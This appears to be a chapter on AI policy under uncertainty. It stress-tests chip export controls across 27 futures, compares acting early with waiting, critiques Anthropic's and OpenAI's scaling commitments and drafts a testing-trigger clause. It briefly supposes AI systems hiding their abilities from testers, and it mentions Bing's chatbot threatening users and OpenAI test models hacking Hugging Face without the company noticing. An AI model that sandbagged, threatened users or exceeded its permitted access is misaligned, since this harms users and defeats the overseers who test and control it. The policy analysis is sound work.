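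Smuggling, rented foreign chips and China's own factories all reduce the American advantage in compute, so the model combines them into a single ratio, *R*. Better algorithms also shorten the lead, as does copying by distillation or theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the AI itself.

The arithmetic that turned a fivefold shortage of compute into a delay of about seven months also works here, once it allows for copying. The lead in months is

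12 × (1 − *d*) × log *R* / log *G*,

where *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes, and *G* is the yearly growth in effective compute, again the improvement in algorithms times 2.5 for the growing stock of chips.

The model uses three values for each uncertain factor:

- The American advantage in compute is 2-fold, 5-fold or 10-fold.
- Algorithms become 3, 6 or 36 times as efficient each year. The first is close to an older estimate, the second is a recent one, and the third is what sixfold would become if algorithms improved at twice the pace (6 × 6).
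- Copying closes none, a quarter or half of the gap.

These make 27 futures, and the control fails in 18 of them. It fails in all nine futures with a twofold advantage in compute, six of the nine with a fivefold advantage, and three of the nine with a tenfold advantage. Those last three all combine copying with algorithms that improve at least sixfold a year. So the control fails if too many chips leak, and it can fail even without leaks if copying and fast algorithmic progress happen together.

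There are three obvious revisions. Stricter enforcement might keep the advantage at fivefold or more. Better security and checks on customers might stop copying from closing more than a quarter of the gap. The government could also help software companies and hospitals fix weaknesses faster, so that a lead of four months would be enough.

| Version of the policy | Failures in 27 futures |
|---|---|
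| Original control | 18 |
| With stricter enforcement | 15 |
| With better protection against copying | 16 |
| With both of these | 12 |
| Original control with faster fixes | 12 |
| With all three revisions | 4 |

Faster fixes remove as many failures as the other two revisions combined. The policy still fails in four futures. In all four, algorithms improve 36-fold a year, some copying occurs, and enforcement barely preserves a fivefold advantage in compute. Someone who thinks these futures are likely would need a different policy, such as one that slows the fastest developers.

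The last step is to show each policy's downsides. Stricter enforcement loses sales for chipmakers and cloud companies. Protection against copying inconveniences honest customers, who may have to prove their identity. Faster fixes cost public money, most of it spent on organizations that have neglected their software. The government still has to decide how much fourteen fewer failures are worth.

A real analysis would need many more factors. This one leaves out Chinese retaliation, the reaction of allies and whether American developers can control their own models, so a policy could pass in all 27 futures and still end in disaster.

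### What researchers have done for AI

Researchers have tried parts of this process on AI, including writing scenarios. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, one in which developers race on and one in which they slow down. They wrote it period by period, threw the draft away and started again, drawing on trends, expert comments and war games. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but that working out a specific one can be valuable even if it is unlikely. The detail also made it possible to grade the scenario a year later. But two endings can't show which of a dozen assumptions determines whether a policy works.

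Others have run tabletop exercises, in which people play officials during an invented crisis. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 where players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Like the scenarios, tabletop exercises are good at exposing assumptions, but a group can play through only a few futures in a day.

Computer models can cover far more. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff links the automation of AI research to its speed, and Epoch AI's GATE model adds the wider economy. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their own model that matched the new acceleration. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. An analyst using Robust Decision Making would sort through runs in much the same way, but to find out which policies would fail, which is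 what a legislator needs to know.

Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in general. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether she can change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the pace of AI would change under a particular treaty. Gan's study of risk ceilings goes further than most because it finds how productive safety research must be before a given policy works, but it varies far fewer assumptions than the water study did. None of this work takes a proposed law through all five steps, from an agreed definition of failure to a revised law with its costs.

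### Three objections

Analysts choose which futures to test, and that choice can determine which policy looks best. In the chip example, restriction and faster fixes tie across the full set of futures. But if an analyst leaves out the nine futures with the fastest algorithmic progress, combining enforcement with protection against copying leaves four failures, while faster fixes alone leave six. Restriction then looks better, and the report might not mention that nine futures were left out.

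An analyst who builds scenarios chooses which futures to consider, but anyone who relies on a single forecast also chooses a future, and that choice is harder to see. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism, two government agencies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that after a large attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. At almost any level of payment above zero, the program saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the program. An analyst can't avoid choosing futures, but she can publish the ranges she tested and let opponents add their own, which would quickly expose the futures she left out.

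The objection that nobody has a trustworthy model of what AI will do is harder to answer. Hydrologists have long records of rain and rivers, but AI forecasters have only a few years of data and, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has systematically replicated their most influential models. Lempert and colleagues reply that their method uses a model only to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, not to predict. This is a fair reply for uncertain numbers, which the analyst can vary, but it doesn't help with a mechanism that the model lacks. If AI systems could hide their abilities from the people who test them, and the model left that out, running it ten thousand times would not reveal the problem. Using several models built by people who disagree reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

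The last objection is that robust policies are bland. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, better testing and forums for international cooperation because these would be useful whenever AGI arrives. Few people would object to any of them, which is partly why they hold up in every scenario. They also don't settle whether to license models or restrict chips.

The method doesn't have to produce a bland policy. The insurance study took a clear side in a political fight, and the water agency committed itself to specific investments. Blandness is more likely when analysts set the bar for passing too low. If the government in the chip example needed a lead of only two months, the original control would fail in just four futures, the same number as the fully revised version does under the current bar. So everyone should agree on the bar before seeing any results, and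 if a policy passes in every future, they should ask whether they set the bar high enough.

### Experts who work with the people affected

Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method, thinks it also calls for a different kind of expert. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025), he argues that experts should use several models instead of relying on predictions, keep learning as events unfold, and work out solutions with the people they affect.

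For the chip control, this could mean a workshop with a cloud company, a chipmaker, a hospital's head of computer security and a Dutch trade official. The hospital's representative might say that a six-month lead is far too short because replacing one system takes her two years. The group would then have to redefine failure, and perhaps conclude that no realistic lead would protect hospitals. An AI researcher working alone could run the model perfectly and never find this out. In the workshop, the researcher's role is close to that of Pielke's honest broker, except that some of the options come from the other participants.

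Such workshops can favor whoever arrives best prepared. A chipmaker can send three full-time modelers, while a hospital can barely spare one person for the afternoon. A public agency could pay for an analyst to work for the smaller participants, and publish the model so that people who weren't invited can test it.

Models for AI policy need to be updated faster than models for water policy. The Inland Empire agency was revising a 25-year plan, while Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast dramatically in under three months. A model with three factors can be updated in an hour, but a detailed one that takes a year to build may be out of date when it's finished. AI researchers should probably start with small models and add a factor only when someone shows that it could change which policy fails.

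## Acting early, setting triggers and revising

A stress test shows the conditions under which a policy fails, but a government also has to decide when to adopt the policy. Rules adopted early may be wrong, and waiting too long may make them useless.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares this to an epidemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, which is also when officials know least about it. They argue that when harm spreads from one system to the next, delay can multiply the damage, while the downsides of acting early are usually more limited. They would let regulators tighten safety standards after worrying interim test results, before the final ones are in. How far this applies to AI depends on how connected the systems are. A faulty model in one hospital's billing office probably won't cause trouble elsewhere,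 but one that manages software for thousands of companies might.

The harms of acting too early are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, and that compliance costs favor large companies over startups. They also warn that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

### The argument over evidence

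In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They also wanted a blueprint of policies for different conditions and more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047.

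Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others, and the record doesn't include disasters that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

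Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. They also found that five of the seventeen researchers, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that their article didn't disclose. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say what they were. Readers should have had that information, though its absence doesn't make the argument wrong.

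Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Companies won't produce it unprompted, since lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing where a court might find them.

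They list fifteen process measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one. California and New York have since enacted several.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani went on to co-write the California Report, which recommended starting with disclosure, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban. They still disagree about how much proof a ban or a license should require. Casper and colleagues may be too optimistic about process rules. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI, which is fair for a company worth billions. But reports are useful only if someone reads them, and the European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people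 when enforcement started.

### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when it is better to wait. Suppose a certain danger from AI has a 0.2 probability of being real. If it is real, it will do society 100 units of harm. A rule against it costs 12 units and reduces the harm to 30.

If the government acts now, it pays 12 for certain and has a 0.2 chance of suffering the remaining harm:

12 + 0.2 × 30 = 18.

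If it never acts, the average cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so acting now is slightly better.

The government could also wait for a clear signal, such as a serious near miss, and then adopt the rule. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it strikes before the signal and costs the full 100. Otherwise the government adopts the rule in time and pays 12 + 30 = 42. The average cost is

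0.2 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 42) ≈ 13.0.

Waiting wins because four times out of five the government never has to pay for the rule.

It can do better by preparing. Suppose it spends 2 on monitoring and on a standby law, which legislators pass now but which takes effect only after the signal. If this cuts the chance that the danger strikes first to 10 percent, the total is

2 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 42) ≈ 11.6.

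The ranking can reverse if the danger is more likely or the preparation works less well:

| Choice | Cost if the probability is 0.2 | Cost if the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 20 | 50 |
| Act now | 18 | 27 |
| Wait, with a 40% chance that the danger strikes first | 13.0 | 32.6 |
| Prepare and wait, with a 30% chance | 13.9 | 31.7 |
| Prepare and wait, with a 10% chance | 11.6 | 25.9 |

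At a probability of 0.5, acting now is better than preparation that cuts the chance of a surprise only to 30 percent (27 against 31.7, where lower is better). Preparation would have to cut that chance below about 14 percent to be better than acting now.

People who disagree about the danger may still agree on a policy. If preparation cuts the chance of a surprise to 10 percent, it has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the probability of the danger between about 11 and 56 percent.

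Two assumptions in the example favor waiting. The first is that the signal never gives a false alarm. If it gave one a quarter of the time when the danger wasn't real, the expected loss from preparing and waiting would be about 14.0 at a probability of 0.2, still less than 18. The second is that a late rule works as well as an early one, which Kolt and colleagues would dispute. If a late rule left more than about 66 of the original 100 in harm, acting now would have the lower expected loss.

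### Adaptive pathways

Planners who expect to learn more later can write possible changes into the plan from the start. They call such a plan an adaptive pathway. It begins with steps worth taking now and lists signposts, the measurements officials will watch. It also includes triggers, the readings that start a review or a change of policy, and a prepared next step so that officials don't have to design one in a crisis.

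Britain's Environment Agency protects London from floods in this way. Its plan for the Thames estuary, approved in 2012, maintains the existing defenses while officials track indicators such as the sea level and the condition of the flood walls. The plan schedules larger works for later in the century, but the agency can start them sooner if the water rises faster. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the date for raising inner London's defenses from 2065 to 2050.

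A pathway for testing frontier models could begin by requiring companies to report how long they tested each model and what they found. Officials would track how often outside testers found a dangerous ability that the company had missed. If this happened too often, a minimum testing period would take effect under a law Congress had already passed.

The minimum period could also have an expiry date, which lowers the cost of acting early by mistake. In the invented example, suppose half of the rule's cost of 12 would come after its third year, and by then everyone can see whether the danger is real. If a rule adopted now expires then unless legislators renew it, the government saves 6 whenever the danger isn't real. The average cost of acting now falls from 18 to 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 6 = 13.2, almost as low as waiting without preparation.

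But a useful law with an expiry date can lapse because legislators are busy with something else. In autumn 2025 an American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks during a budget deadlock. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the expiry date well away from budget deadlines and requiring an expert review several months before that date.

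### Matching triggers to policies

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think security rules should be triggered when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody is selling the model yet. Governments therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. An ability shown in a laboratory may make little difference to a real attack, so officials also have to ask what else an attacker would need.

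Labor policy can wait for observable effects such as lost jobs or falling wages, except for programs that take years to expand, such as unemployment insurance and retraining. Governments should expand these before the effects appear. If AI replaced many office workers within a few months, a government that had only watched the statistics would not have these programs ready.

Sarma and colleagues would fund research and training continuously, without any trigger, because stopping and restarting wastes money.

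They suggest some triggers for reviewing a whole strategy, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting such events set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached near-maximum scores on tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

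This history can also support the case for firmer triggers. No law named a professional exam as a reason to act, so no official had to do anything when a model passed one. Kolt and colleagues found a similar gap in the main AI governance frameworks, which can all be revised but don't specify what information should lead to a revision. They think leaving this open has advantages, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. A trigger could combine firmness and flexibility by requiring officials to decide by a certain date but letting them depart from the planned response if they publicly explain why.

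### What happened to the companies' commitments

AI companies have already set triggers for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, or pause development if it couldn't do so in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies with such frameworks.

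Anthropic kept the first commitment that came due. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including software that screens users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that these safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But eight days before introducing them, the company narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That may be right, but the company still weakened its commitment just before it had to comply.

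In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its commitments for more capable models. It dropped the promise to pause and turned its future commitment to protect models against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development. It kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

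Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

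OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability. The company won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about competitors.

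OpenAI also removed its two lower levels, "Low" and "Medium". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that they arguably had no practical effect, but that it is a shame to lose them because they helped people compare models. They could also have shown how close a model was to the next trigger.

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite also praised parts of it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but gave it credit for admitting this openly. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive because they thought the new risk reports and a published list of safety goals made the company more transparent. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to take expensive measures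 or stop work.

So far, Anthropic has met a commitment that it could keep alone without falling behind its competitors, and has withdrawn those that might have made it fall behind. That is roughly what you would expect from a voluntary promise in a competitive industry, and it is a good reason to put the most burdensome triggers into law, where they bind every company at once.

### How triggers fail

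A trigger based on a test stops working when models score too high for the test to tell them apart or show how risky they are. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and the leading models' scores were soon too close together to show which model was better. Anthropic has the same problem with its biology tests. Its models pass most of the ones it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high.

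People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's old policy had a trigger for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a single, higher threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, then revised the wording in April and July. Under the July version, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to progress at twice its earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. METR estimated in November that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. If METR's measure of progress matches Anthropic's definition, that estimate is right on the threshold, with a range that extends to both sides.

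People disagree even about what the original promise meant. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. A commenter under the same post on LessWrong replied that employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies. Williams and Freund's history gives each side some support. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the next version let it do so whenever a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

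Even a clear measurement may change nothing if nobody has to act on it. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of its models crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to respond. This mostly didn't happen, partly because the measurements were ambiguous and partly because the federal government cared more about competition.

AI can also change faster than people can measure it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help people with biological work, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-monthly report now covers about as much change as a yearly one used to. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously, since each is imperfect and an annual assessment would be too slow.

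### A registry of planned responses

Company triggers mostly cover what a single company should do before an accident. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, worries that when an accident happens, companies and officials will be discussing their responses for the first time. He cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. When players didn't know the exact danger point, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. He attributes this to uncertainty about what the others would do.

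His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of possible emergencies, and a public authority would keep the registry. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and organize drills. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential, because the plans would also be useful to attackers.

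Such a registry might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's test models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would already have named someone with the power to shut the agents down, and Hugging Face would have known whom to call. If OpenAI and a cloud provider were each counting on the other to stop the agents, the authority could have spotted this in their filings. But filing a plan would not have helped OpenAI notice that it had lost control, which it learned only when Hugging Face told it.

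Companies also have good reason to keep their plans vague, because a clear commitment limits their choices later. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a company that risks losing money will set its trigger as high as it is allowed to, so someone outside the company would have to set the limit.

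Mengesha admits that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, that regulated companies might capture it, and that organizations might file impressive plans they can't carry out. Drills are the best protection against empty plans because they can reveal, before a real emergency, that a company can't reach its own emergency contact. A basic version would need only some scenarios, a reviewing body, regular exercises and participants willing to file plans, so one country or a few companies could start without a treaty.

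### Writing a trigger clause

The safety tester could propose a trigger instead of asking Congress to impose a minimum testing period at once. Her clause might read:

> The Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall test every frontier model for thirty days after its release, using tests that the developer has not seen. Within fourteen days after each test, the Center shall publish how many of the last twelve models had a listed dangerous ability that the developer did not report before release. If the number is two or more, then from the thirtieth day after that deadline no developer may release a frontier model that it has tested for less than thirty days. If the Center misses the deadline, the requirement begins as if the number were two. The Center may suspend the requirement for up to ninety days if it publishes its reasons. The requirement expires after two years unless Congress renews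 it.

The measure is the number of models with an ability that the developer missed or failed to report, and the threshold is two in twelve. The Center does the counting because it doesn't sell models and loses nothing by reporting a bad result. It has a deadline of fourteen days. The resulting action is a minimum testing period that Congress has already approved. This requirement begins even if the Center publishes nothing, so delay can't block it. The Center can still suspend the requirement when circumstances make it unwise.

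The threshold of two will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose that developers miss a dangerous ability in only 5 percent of models and that the misses are independent. The Center would still have a 12 percent chance of finding at least two misses in any twelve models, which would start the requirement without much need. If developers miss one in 20 percent of models, the chance is 73 percent, so more than a quarter of the time the Center would find too few to act on a serious problem. With a threshold of one, the chances of starting the requirement would be 46 and 93 percent. The tester can calculate these numbers, but legislators have to decide which mistake is worse.

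The clause is also slow. The requirement would begin 74 days after the second bad model was released, and at double the earlier pace, that is enough time for about five months' worth of progress at the old rate. That delay may be acceptable for an ability that helps criminals write better phishing emails. For one that helps people make a biological weapon, even one release could be too many, especially if the developer publishes the weights. The government would need a separate power to stop such a model before release, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.
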